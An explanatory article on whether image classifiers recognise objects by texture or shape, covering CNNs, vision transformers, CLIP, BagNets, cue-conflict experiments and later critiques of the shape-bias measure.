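# Do image classifiers rely on memorised textures, and why do imperceptible changes fool them?

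## What does an image classifier do, and what is claimed about it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of categories, such as "tabby cat", "grey fox" or "strawberry". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in this arithmetic, which are called weights. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) date the shift to neural networks to 2012, when a University of Toronto team used one to win the field's main annual contest.

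For some years, the usual explanation for the success of image classifiers was that they recognise objects by shape: early layers of the network respond to edges, later layers combine edges into wheels and windows, and the last layers combine those into a car. Another explanation has since become common, that the networks match memorised surface texture, such as fur for a cat or brick for a wall, and capture little about shape. The evidence usually cited for this is a photograph with changes too small for a person to see, which the network now labels as something absurd.

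### From pixels to probabilities

A digital colour image is a block of numbers with a height, a width and three colour channels (red, green and blue). In the common 8-bit format, each number is a whole number from 0 to 255 (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A typical input is 224 pixels high and 224 wide. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) used this size for its widely copied VGG networks. An image of this size contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The count of possible images has more than 362,000 digits, and almost all of them look like television static. A change of 1 in any of an image's numbers is about 0.4% of that number's range.

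Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write a classifier as a function

f : ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}

where m is the number of pixel values and k the number of categories. In the standard case m is 150,528 and k is 1,000. Inside the function, the network computes a score z for every category, and a last step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

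pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The category with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) shows the output of ResNet-50, a widely used network, for an ordinary photograph of a cat: 71.1% tabby cat, 17.3% grey fox, 3.3% Siamese cat. The other 997 categories share the remaining 8.3%.

### Training and testing

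Training starts from mostly random weights and improves them using labelled examples. This requires a measure of error, called the loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy. For one image, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct category. If the cat above is labelled "tabby cat", the loss is −ln 0.711, or 0.34. If the correct label were "grey fox", the loss would be 1.75. A network that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 categories would have a loss of 6.9 on every image.

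The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, compare the average loss to a hilly landscape, where the gradient gives the steepest way down. Each step uses a small sample of the training images, so it follows only a noisy estimate of that direction. In a lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) compared training to looking for a village in the valley by walking downhill in fog. Simonyan and Zisserman used 256 images per step and took 370,000 steps, about 74 passes through their training images, to set between 133 and 144 million weights.

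This procedure doesn't require the network to use shape. The loss falls whenever the probability of the correct category rises, whether the network used a cat's outline, its coat pattern or the sofa behind it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what a trained network relies on.

A low loss on the training images is also weak evidence that the network has learned anything general, since it might have memorised their labels. Researchers therefore measure performance on a test set of images that were not used in training. The standard source of both training and test images is the part of ImageNet used in its annual contest. Russakovsky and colleagues give its size from 2012 on as 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, with between 732 and 1,300 images in each, plus 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. Because the validation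 labels are public, many papers use the validation images as their test set. The categories are fine-grained and include 120 breeds of dog.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the most probable category is the correct one. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct category is among the five most probable. The classification of the cat photograph would count as correct on both measures if the label were "tabby cat", but only on the top-5 measure if it were "Siamese cat". Top-5 accuracy is used because each ImageNet photograph has only one label, even if it shows several objects. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture that contains a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry"; a program can't determine from the picture which fruit the labellers chose. The winning network of 2012 had a top-5 accuracy of 83.6%, against 73.8% for the runner-up.

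### Convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP

A convolutional network (CNN) processes an image with filters, which are small grids of weights (3 × 3 in the VGG networks). The network places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the results, then moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats. The output is a new grid, with high values wherever the patch resembled the filter's pattern. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's output. Steps between these layers set negative values to zero or keep only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block.

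Each number in these grids is a unit, and the region of the image that can affect it is its receptive field. The receptive field is 3 × 3 pixels after one 3 × 3 layer, 5 × 5 after two and 7 × 7 after three, and it grows much faster with the steps that shrink the grid. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in the software library that goes with *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, put the receptive field of ResNet-50's last layer at 483 pixels across, over twice the width of a 224-pixel image. In principle, then, such a network can use a whole cat at once. But Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that the pixels in a receptive field do not count equally. A central pixel can affect the unit by many paths through the layers and a pixel at the edge by very few, so influence falls off from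 the centre roughly like a bell curve. They derive that in a stack of n identical layers, the nominal width grows in proportion to n, but the effective width grows only with √n. The derivation assumes simplified networks, and they also observed that training enlarges the effective region, so the result gives reason to doubt that a CNN uses the whole cat but does not show that it fails to.

A vision transformer (ViT) can combine information from the whole image from its first layer on, instead of building up from small regions to large ones. The ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for a 224-pixel image. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a second list that encodes the patch's position. In a step called self-attention, the network updates every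 patch's list with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, and computes the weights from the patches' contents. An ear in one corner can therefore affect how the network processes a paw in the opposite corner. A CNN's design builds in the importance of neighbouring pixels, whereas a ViT has to learn almost all spatial relations from data, so it needs more training images. Trained on ImageNet alone, the ViTs scored a few percentage points below CNNs of similar size, and they matched or beat them only with 14 to 300 million training images. Comparisons between ViTs and CNNs are often harder to interpret because the models differ in the amount of training data as well as in design.

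CLIP differs from both in its training data. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. One network, which may be a CNN or a ViT, turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for the text. Training adjusts both networks, using 32,768 pairs at a time, to make the lists more similar for matching images and texts and less similar for mismatched ones. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a tabby cat." CLIP then chooses the category whose caption has the list most similar to the image's list. Any category names can be used without retraining. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% top-1 and 95% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's labelled training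 images.

### Texture, local shape and global shape

The fur in the cat photograph is a texture, which Geirhos and colleagues define as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics". This means that measurements such as the average brightness, or how often a dark stripe follows a light one, are about the same throughout the region. Two small squares cut from the cat's flank would give similar measurements, but a square containing an eye would give different ones.

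A local shape is a contour or part that fits within a small region, such as an eye, the triangle of an ear or the curve of a paw. Global shape is the arrangement of the whole, with two ears on top of a round head, the head at one end of a long body and the tail at the other. Cutting the photograph into nine squares and shuffling them would destroy the global shape but leave most of the fur, and probably an ear or an eye, intact. Using much smaller squares would break up the ears and eyes too, leaving only the fur recognisable.

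Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, treat colour as a separate cue and divide shape into the outline of the object (global) and the form of its parts (local). They also define texture slightly differently, as repetitive patterns, rapid variation over short distances, and fine surface detail.

The boundary between shape and texture is blurry. Geirhos and colleagues observe that a single bottle has a shape, with a neck, shoulders and a base, but many bottles side by side form a texture, because each part of the row looks like the others. Likewise, one stripe on the cat is a contour, but many stripes together make up the texture of its coat. Whether something counts as texture depends on the scale at which it is viewed and how often it repeats, so two experimenters can both remove "texture" from an image and remove different things.

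Local shape is the hardest feature to place in the debate over texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues state their texture hypothesis as a comparison between texture and *global* shape. A classifier that answered "cat" because it found an eye and an ear anywhere in the picture would be using neither global shape nor a texture such as fur. An experiment that offers only those two options has to count this classifier as using one of them, and the choice can decide the result.

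### Three claims in one

The popular criticism of image classifiers combines three claims, that they memorise training photographs, that they rely on texture, and that invisible changes fool them. Any of these could be true while the others were false. A network might learn from thousands of cats that a certain kind of fur goes with the label "cat" without storing any particular photograph. Another might store every training photograph and compare new ones with them by outline. Reliance on texture also doesn't by itself explain why invisible changes fool a classifier, since people can see textures such as fur.

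The texture claim is that classifiers rely more on surface pattern than on shape. A cue-conflict image has the shape of one category and the texture of another. If classifiers mostly assign such images to the texture's category, that supports the claim, as does a sharp drop in accuracy when texture is removed. The claim loses support if accuracy mostly holds without texture but drops sharply without shape.

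"Memory" needs a narrow meaning, because in a loose sense everything a network has learned is stored in its weights. In the narrow sense, a classifier has memorised a training image if it labels that image correctly only because the image was in the training set. An image that the network labels correctly after training with it, but wrongly after the same training without it, would be evidence of memorisation. Equal success with and without the image would be evidence against it, as would high accuracy on new images, provided they really are new. Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed copies of the test images from their largest training collections for this reason.

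The claim that imperceptible changes fool classifiers contradicts an assumption that Szegedy and colleagues describe, which is that a classifier that gets an image right should also get right every image within some small distance of it. The reasoning is that a tiny change to the pixels does not turn a cat into something else. They called slightly altered images that break this rule "adversarial examples". The claim is true if someone can reliably find such images within a limit (the perturbation budget) too tight for people to notice the change. It is false for a given classifier if its answers stay the same under every change within that limit. This is far harder to establish, since a failed attack may only have been a weak one.

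## What is the evidence that classifiers go by texture?

Some evidence supported the belief that CNNs combine edges and parts into objects. Visualisations of what activates a network's late layers often show object parts. CNNs were also the best available predictors of activity in the brain areas people use to recognise objects, and people recognise objects mainly by shape. Geirhos and colleagues call this belief the shape hypothesis and quote the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who wrote in 2015 that a network's high-level units "appear to learn representations of shapes occurring in natural images".

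This evidence is ambiguous because a cat's shape and fur almost always appear together in photographs, so a unit that responds to cats' heads could be responding to either. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers in Tübingen and Los Angeles tried to separate the two, and most of their results counted against the shape hypothesis.

### Texture statistics

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to generate new samples of a texture, such as a patch of gravel that looks like the original without copying it. They were not trying to test how networks recognise objects. Their task required a description that records which features an image contains but not where they are. They took this description from VGG-19, a 19-layer VGG network trained on ImageNet.

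If Fᵢₖ is the value that filter i of a layer gives at position k, the layer's Gram matrix has one entry for every pair of filters:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Suppose that at four positions a filter for dark stripes gives 2, 0, 1, 0 and a filter for orange gives 1, 0, 3, 0. Their entry is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 5. It is high because the two filters respond in the same places, as they would on a tiger. If the orange were elsewhere, with values 0, 1, 0, 3, the entry would be 0. But shuffling the four positions in the same way for both filters leaves the entry at 5, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The matrix therefore records that stripes and orange occur together, but not where. It remains a standard description of texture, and *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) uses it to compare several CNNs.

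Gatys and colleagues generated textures by starting from random noise and changing its pixels by gradient descent until its Gram matrices matched those of the original image. The results were almost indistinguishable from many natural textures, although the method sometimes failed on very regular ones such as brick walls. Given a photograph of an object, it produced a jumble that kept small regions intact but lost their overall arrangement.

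They then tested how well a classifier could do with this description. They computed Gram matrices for the ImageNet training images and trained a linear classifier on them, which computes just one weighted sum per category. With the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer, it reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.7%, compared with 88.6% for the complete VGG-19 on the same images. Discarding the positions of all the features in that layer had lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

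The Gram matrix discards only the positions of features, and the features themselves may be large, so the experiment does not show that texture alone is nearly enough for ImageNet. A unit in VGG-19's last pooling layer has a nominal receptive field of 268 pixels, which is wider than the 224-pixel image. Such a unit could respond to an entire cat, and the Gram matrix would preserve the response. The effective receptive field is narrower, but the experiment did not limit it.

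### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with bag-of-local-features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, limited how much of the image each unit can respond to. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters, which take in a single position and so don't enlarge the receptive field. Depending on how many 3 × 3 filters remain, each unit can respond to a square at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide.

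A BagNet starts with one such patch and turns it into a list of 2,048 numbers. A linear classifier converts the list into 1,000 scores, one per category, with no information about the rest of the image. The network does the same for every other patch and then averages the scores:

z꜀ = (1/P) Σₚ s꜀(p)

Here s꜀(p) is the score of patch p for category c, and P is the number of patches. Softmax turns the 1,000 averages into probabilities as usual.

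The average is the same whatever the order of the patches, so a BagNet can't use how they fit together. In Brendel and Bethge's example, an image of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a regular photograph of a bicycle. The name comes from the "bag-of-features" classifiers that were common before deep learning, which counted local features and ignored their arrangement. Those earlier classifiers had reached at most 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

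With 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of the image's area, BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. With 17-pixel patches it reached 80.5%, about the level of a single AlexNet, the type of network the Toronto team won with in 2012. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for 9-pixel patches, which cover less than 0.2% of the image, and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. So a network that has learned to do without global shape loses at most a few percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet.

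Each patch has its own scores, so Brendel and Bethge could see which patches counted most. The network often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in the training photographs hold up their catch. It identified flamingos by their beaks, book jackets by their lettering and bridegrooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. Eyes and legs mattered for other animals. Few of these features are textures like fur or brickwork, and beaks and fingers are local shapes. BagNets are strong evidence that small regions are enough to classify ImageNet images, but much weaker evidence that surface pattern is enough.

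Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks, which can combine distant parts of an image, work in the same way. They ran several tests, and the results depended on the network. When they used the method of Gatys and colleagues to turn photographs into jumbled textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the jumbled images very hard to recognise. The comparison somewhat favours VGG-16, because the jumbled images preserve the statistics of a network's features, not those of human vision. The method doesn't work with ResNets, so there is no matching figure for them.

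Brendel and Bethge also used a test that works on any network. They covered separate squares of an image one at a time, noted how much each one lowered the score, and then covered them all at once. In a BagNet, the separate losses add up exactly to the joint loss if the squares are far enough apart. In VGG-16 they nearly did once the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart, so the network was close to a bag of local features. Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from simple addition, which means that they combined information over longer distances. They were also less affected when Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 small squares that mattered most to a BagNet with 17-pixel patches, about an eighth of the image. The average probability of the leading category was then 15% for VGG-16, 26% for ResNet-50 and 37% for the deeper ResNet-152.

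### Silhouettes and edges

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks need texture by removing it from images. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories of animals, vehicles and household objects. They made a greyscale copy of each photograph, a copy with the object as a solid black silhouette, and a copy with only edges. People and networks recognised nearly all the colour and greyscale images. The networks were much less accurate than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was wider on the edge images.

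This looks like a dependence on texture, but Geirhos and colleagues themselves pointed to another explanation. The networks had trained on photographs and never on line drawings, and CNNs tend to do badly on unfamiliar types of image even when the missing information is irrelevant. For example, in an earlier study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with salt-and-pepper noise, in which random pixels turn black or white. They then tested it on images with uniform noise, which looks much the same to people, and its accuracy was no better than guessing. A network may therefore fail on edge drawings because the texture is missing or simply because the type of image is unfamiliar.

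### The cue-conflict experiment

To avoid this problem, Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images for their main experiment. These images keep both shape and texture, and they look more like natural photographs than silhouettes or edge drawings do.

They used 48 further images for the textures, three per category. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no typical surface, so for these they used pictures of many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. They kept only object and texture images that all four networks in the study classified correctly. Otherwise a network might fail to go by a cat's shape because it couldn't recognise that particular cat.

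They combined the two kinds of image by style transfer, which builds on the texture method of Gatys and colleagues. A computer adjusts the pixels of a new image to make its Gram matrices match those of the texture image and its responses in a deeper layer match those of the object image, position by position. One result is a cat whose whole body is covered in an elephant's wrinkled grey skin.

Of the 7,680 possible combinations of the 160 objects and 48 textures, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280, five for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. They left 80 of these out of the analysis because the shape and texture categories were the same, so there was no conflict.

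Ten people each saw all 1,280 images. Each trial began with a small square to look at, followed by the image for 300 milliseconds and a pattern of noise for 200 milliseconds. The noise was meant to limit the brain's processing after a first pass, because the networks make only one pass. (The paper's appendix gives 200 milliseconds for the image, which better fits the reported session length of 47 minutes.) People then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions were neutral and told them there was "no right or wrong answer".

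The networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. These designs date from 2012 to 2015, and the results apply to networks of that generation.

A network returns probabilities for 1,000 ImageNet categories, so comparing it with people requires translating these into the 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues used WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a tabby cat is a kind of cat, so "tabby cat" counts as "cat". The earlier study of noise, whose procedure they followed, added up the probabilities of the ImageNet categories that belong to each of the 16 and took the category with the largest total as the network's answer. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) used the single most probable ImageNet category among those that belong to any of the 16. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), which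 counts 227 such categories, uses the average instead of the sum. The choice can matter for doubtful images. If a hundred breeds of dog each have a probability of 0.2%, the sum for "dog" is 20%, but the average is 0.2%.

The cat with elephant skin is an easy case under any of these rules. ResNet-50 recognised the plain photograph as a tabby cat. For a picture of elephant skin alone, its probabilities were 81.4% Indian elephant, 10.3% indri (a lemur) and 8.2% black swan. For the combined image, the same three categories came top in the same order, with 63.9%, 26.4% and 9.6%. The other 997 categories, including every kind of cat, shared only about 0.1%. The network's answer of "elephant" counts as a decision for texture, while a person's click on "cat" would count as a decision for shape.

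The shape bias summarises these decisions over all the conflict images:

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

N(shape) is the number of images that a person or network assigned to the shape's category, and N(texture) is the number assigned to the texture's category. Answers that match neither, such as "truck" for the elephant-skinned cat, are not counted. A network with 100 shape answers, 300 texture answers and 800 others therefore has the same shape bias, 25%, as one with 300 shape answers and 900 texture answers. Answers that matched neither category were common, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks.

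| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The difference between people and networks is very large, and it held up in several checks. Ten other people told to ignore the textures gave almost the same answers as those given neutral instructions. Another ten told to ignore the shapes still showed a substantial shape bias, so people seem to find it hard to go by texture even when they try. Much deeper, wider and smaller networks were also biased towards texture, as was a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. This bias isn't built into the networks' design, however, since a ResNet-50 trained on images with misleading textures had a shape bias of 81%.

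The experiment measures which cue determines a network's answer when texture and shape conflict. In an ordinary photograph the two cues agree, and a network may use both. For example, a classifier might give a category 3 points if the texture matches and 2 if the shape does. For the cat with elephant skin, "elephant" would get 3 points and "cat" 2. The classifier would choose the texture category for every other conflict image too, so its shape bias would be 0%. But for a normal photograph of a cat, "cat" would get 5 points, 2 of them from shape. ResNet-50's shape bias of 22.1% is therefore compatible with shape contributing a lot in everyday use. It does rule out that these networks treat shape as the deciding cue, as people do. Critics have since objected to both the images and the formula.

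### Texture inside an outline

Matthias Bethge co-wrote all three of the main studies so far, on texture statistics, BagNets and cue conflict, and the conflict images depend on the texture method he helped develop. Similar tests by a group in Los Angeles, using different images, are therefore useful. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled 40 silhouettes, half of them animals and half man-made objects, with the surfaces of other things. One was a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, and another was a camel with the stripes of a zebra. Unlike in style transfer, the texture stopped at the object's outline.

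When VGG-19 chose among all 1,000 categories, its first answer matched the shape in 5 of the 40 images, the texture in 4 and neither in the rest. For an aeroplane covered in otter fur, its top three answers were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". When Baker and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the shape and texture categories, the texture category scored higher in 23 images and the shape category in 17. Shape's share, 42.5%, is far higher than the 17.2% for the closely related VGG-16 in the cue-conflict experiment, but the two figures come from different procedures.

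Geirhos and colleagues ran a similar control with 32 people, using texture images cut to the outline of an object, and also found a weaker texture bias in the networks than with style transfer. They considered these images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separate in them. Even so, the strength of the preference for texture evidently depends on how researchers create the conflict between the two cues. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the Los Angeles group, summarises the 2018 result by stating that the networks classified by texture when the cues conflicted, which is a stronger claim than a count of 23 to 17 can support.

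Within that total, shape had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest some possible reasons. Sofas come in many fabrics, while leopards' coats are much alike, so training could reduce the weight the network gives to texture for sofas but not for leopards. Animals also change their outline when they move. Or the network may be using small contours, such as the claw of a hammer, which distinguish tools from each other better than they distinguish mammals.

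A network might also contain information about shape that a stronger texture cue overrides, which Baker and colleagues call the latency problem. They therefore tested images in which misleading texture was weaker or absent. With photographs of 20 glass figurines, neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet gave a correct first answer, and VGG-19 had the right category among its top five only twice. It labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass polar bear "can opener". With 40 outline drawings, VGG-19 again had the right category in its top five only twice. It did better with 40 black silhouettes, placing the right category in its top five for 20 of them and first for 12. But the top-five count fell to 7 when the silhouettes were white on black and to 9 when they were red on white, although the shapes had not changed. The worry about unfamiliar images applies to all these failures. The successes are more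 informative, because a solid black silhouette has no surface pattern, so VGG-19 must have been using contours of some kind in those cases.

To find out whether VGG-19 relied on global shape or local contours, Baker and colleagues altered six silhouettes that it had classified correctly. First, they cut up each object and rearranged the parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local contours. VGG-19 still ranked the correct category in its top five for five of the six images, while people who saw them for one second named only 23% correctly. In a second version, they kept the global shape but gave the outline a sawtooth edge. People named 92% of these images correctly, but VGG-19 did not rank the correct category in its top five for any of them.

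The paper tested only six silhouettes on one network, which is a small basis for concluding that such networks have no access to global shape. The failure on jagged outlines may again be partly due to unfamiliarity, since VGG-19 often took them for curly-haired dogs such as poodles. But unfamiliarity can't explain why VGG-19 still classified a dismembered camel correctly, since that image is at least as strange as a jagged one. Texture can't explain it either, because the pieces were plain black. Only local shape was left for the network to use, and the cue-conflict experiment did not measure that separately.

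## Does the evidence for texture hold up under better tests?

Cue conflict has become the standard test of whether a classifier favours shape or texture. In 2025 and 2026, several groups criticised its images and its score, and built other tests. The results differ on texture, largely because the tests measure different things, but they differ much less on global shape.

### Flaws in the cue-conflict test

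Style transfer spreads a texture over the whole picture, so a cat with elephant skin also has elephant skin behind it. Burgert and colleagues object that this favours texture, because a CNN adds up local evidence from every position in the image. It finds evidence for an elephant everywhere, but evidence for a cat only where the cat is.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, erased the texture outside the object's outline to test the effect of the background. Shape bias rose consistently and substantially across 86 networks, although neither the networks nor the shapes had changed. It rose about as much as it does when networks are retrained on images with misleading textures. The result fits the weaker texture preference that Baker and colleagues found in 2018 when they kept the texture inside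 the outline.

The texture images also contain shapes, since many show rows of objects. In an example from Burgert and colleagues, a boat with the texture of chairs still shows contours from the chairs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested how well the conflict images separate the two cues. They compared how well networks recognised each category in the conflict images, in silhouettes (global shape) and in edge drawings (local shape). The categories that networks recognised well by shape in the conflict images were mainly those they recognised well in edge drawings, not in silhouettes. Categories recognised well by texture also tended, to some extent, to be recognised well in the pure shape images. So a "shape" answer in this test may reflect local contours, and a "texture" answer may partly reflect shape.

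Some of the cues are also hard to see. When style transfer gives a keyboard the texture of an elephant, the keyboard is barely visible. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name shapes and textures, and used Fleiss' kappa to measure their agreement, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For the cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture. The human shape bias of 95.9% may therefore arise partly because people couldn't identify the textures.

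People in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes of the 16 categories. Burgert and colleagues suspect that this steered them towards shape, especially when they were unsure. Their own experiment used written category names, but its images had no conflicting cues, so it doesn't show how much the silhouettes mattered.

The score can also mislead because it is a ratio. Kim and colleagues point out that accuracies of 8% for shape and 2% for texture give the same shape bias as 80% and 20%. When they stored the weights of several ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, the networks' shape bias rose even though their accuracy on ImageNet fell. Separate tests of each cue showed that the networks had become worse at recognising both shape and texture.

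Finally, the test considers only 16 categories. If a network's first choice among 1,000 is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the answer becomes "cat", because rabbits are not on the list. Kim and colleagues found that, under this restriction, ImageNet-trained CNNs on average named the shape in 20% of conflict images and the texture in 30%. With all 1,000 categories allowed, the figures were 4% and 21%. Dividing the shape figure by the sum of the two gives 40% with the restriction and 16% without it, so this flaw makes the networks look less biased towards texture than they are. The other flaws mostly make them look more biased. Together, the flaws make the measured size of the texture bias unreliable, but none of them shows that CNNs decide mainly by shape.

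### Preference, reliance and sufficiency

Even a flawless cue-conflict test would measure only preference, meaning which cue a network follows when two cues disagree. It would not measure reliance, which is how much accuracy the network loses when one cue is missing, or sufficiency, which is how much accuracy it can reach when only one cue is present.

A classifier can always prefer texture in conflict images without relying on it at all. The classifier from the earlier example has this preference because it gives 3 points for texture and 2 for shape. But if someone smooths away the fur in an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still has 2 points and every other category has none, so the classifier loses no accuracy. It doesn't rely on shape either, because the 3 points for texture are enough to identify the cat when shape is removed.

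The same thing can happen to some extent in real networks, although their other categories also collect points from the background or from partial matches. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, examined the internal layers of CNNs instead of their final answers. They found that the networks learned most of their information about overall shape in the first few passes through the training images, and encoded it largely in the last few layers. This doesn't establish that the networks used shape to classify, because a network can hold information that has little influence on its answers.

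### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues, who presented their work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, set out to measure reliance. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories, and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, each about 75 pixels wide.
- To disrupt local shape as well, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
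- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from 16 written names or clicked "not clear". The networks classified the same images. A network's answer counted as correct if it gave a combined probability above 50% to the ImageNet categories that belong under the correct name.

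The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each model kept. ResNet50-standard is a ResNet-50 with basic training, and ResNet50-sota is the same design trained with a modern procedure. EfficientNet and ConvNeXtV2 are newer CNNs.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50-standard | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
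| ResNet50-sota | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (ViT version) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

A classifier that relied mainly on fur texture should stay accurate when shown 37-pixel tiles of fur in any order. ResNet50-standard did not, and it kept most of its accuracy when the texture was weaker. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely predominantly on local shape, and that this may have been misread as a texture bias in the original experiment.

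Texture mattered more when the categories were finer. For a ResNet-50 classifying among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the average category kept 62% of its accuracy when smoothing weakened texture and 24% when shuffling disrupted local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of categories. The exceptions make sense. Shuffling hurt accuracy unusually little on zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, and smoothing hurt it unusually badly on Chesapeake Bay retrievers, a dog breed known for its wavy coat.

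Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their method weakens features but can't fully isolate them. Smoothed images still contain some texture, and shuffled images still contain some shape. The alterations also add artefacts, such as the block pattern left by shuffling. Some of the newer networks had trained on images with blanked-out squares, which may have prepared them for shuffled tiles. The brief displays and short list of categories limit what we can conclude about human vision. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so the results are about easy images.

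A bigger problem is that the two losses are comparable only if the filter and the shuffle do similar amounts of damage. Burgert and colleagues measured the damage with two texture scores and two shape scores, each set to 1 for the original image. A filter of nearly the same strength as the one in the experiment left an average texture score of 0.52 and a shape score of 0.80. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left a shape score of only 0.18. By these measures, the experiment's filter removed about half of the texture, while its shuffle removed about four fifths of the shape.

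The scores are also questionable. Shuffling left the texture score at 1.00, but the formula caps that score at 1, so it can't reflect the sharp new edges between tiles. The shape scores compare edges at the same pixel positions, which makes them very sensitive to shifts in position. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) moved an image sideways by five pixels, and the shape scores dropped sharply although the object was as recognisable as before.

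Jiang and colleagues therefore tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They used fixed formulas, not a neural network, to measure the detail in 21 regions of each image at several scales. A statistical method then found the combinations of these measurements that best separated the 16 categories in the original photographs. Their damage index compares how distinct the categories are before and after an alteration:

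J = (scatter between categories) / (scatter within categories)

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

If J falls from 4 to 1, for example, the index is 0.75. They weakened texture with Gaussian blur, which smooths everything, and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which warps the image. At similar values of the index, all five CNNs they tested, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

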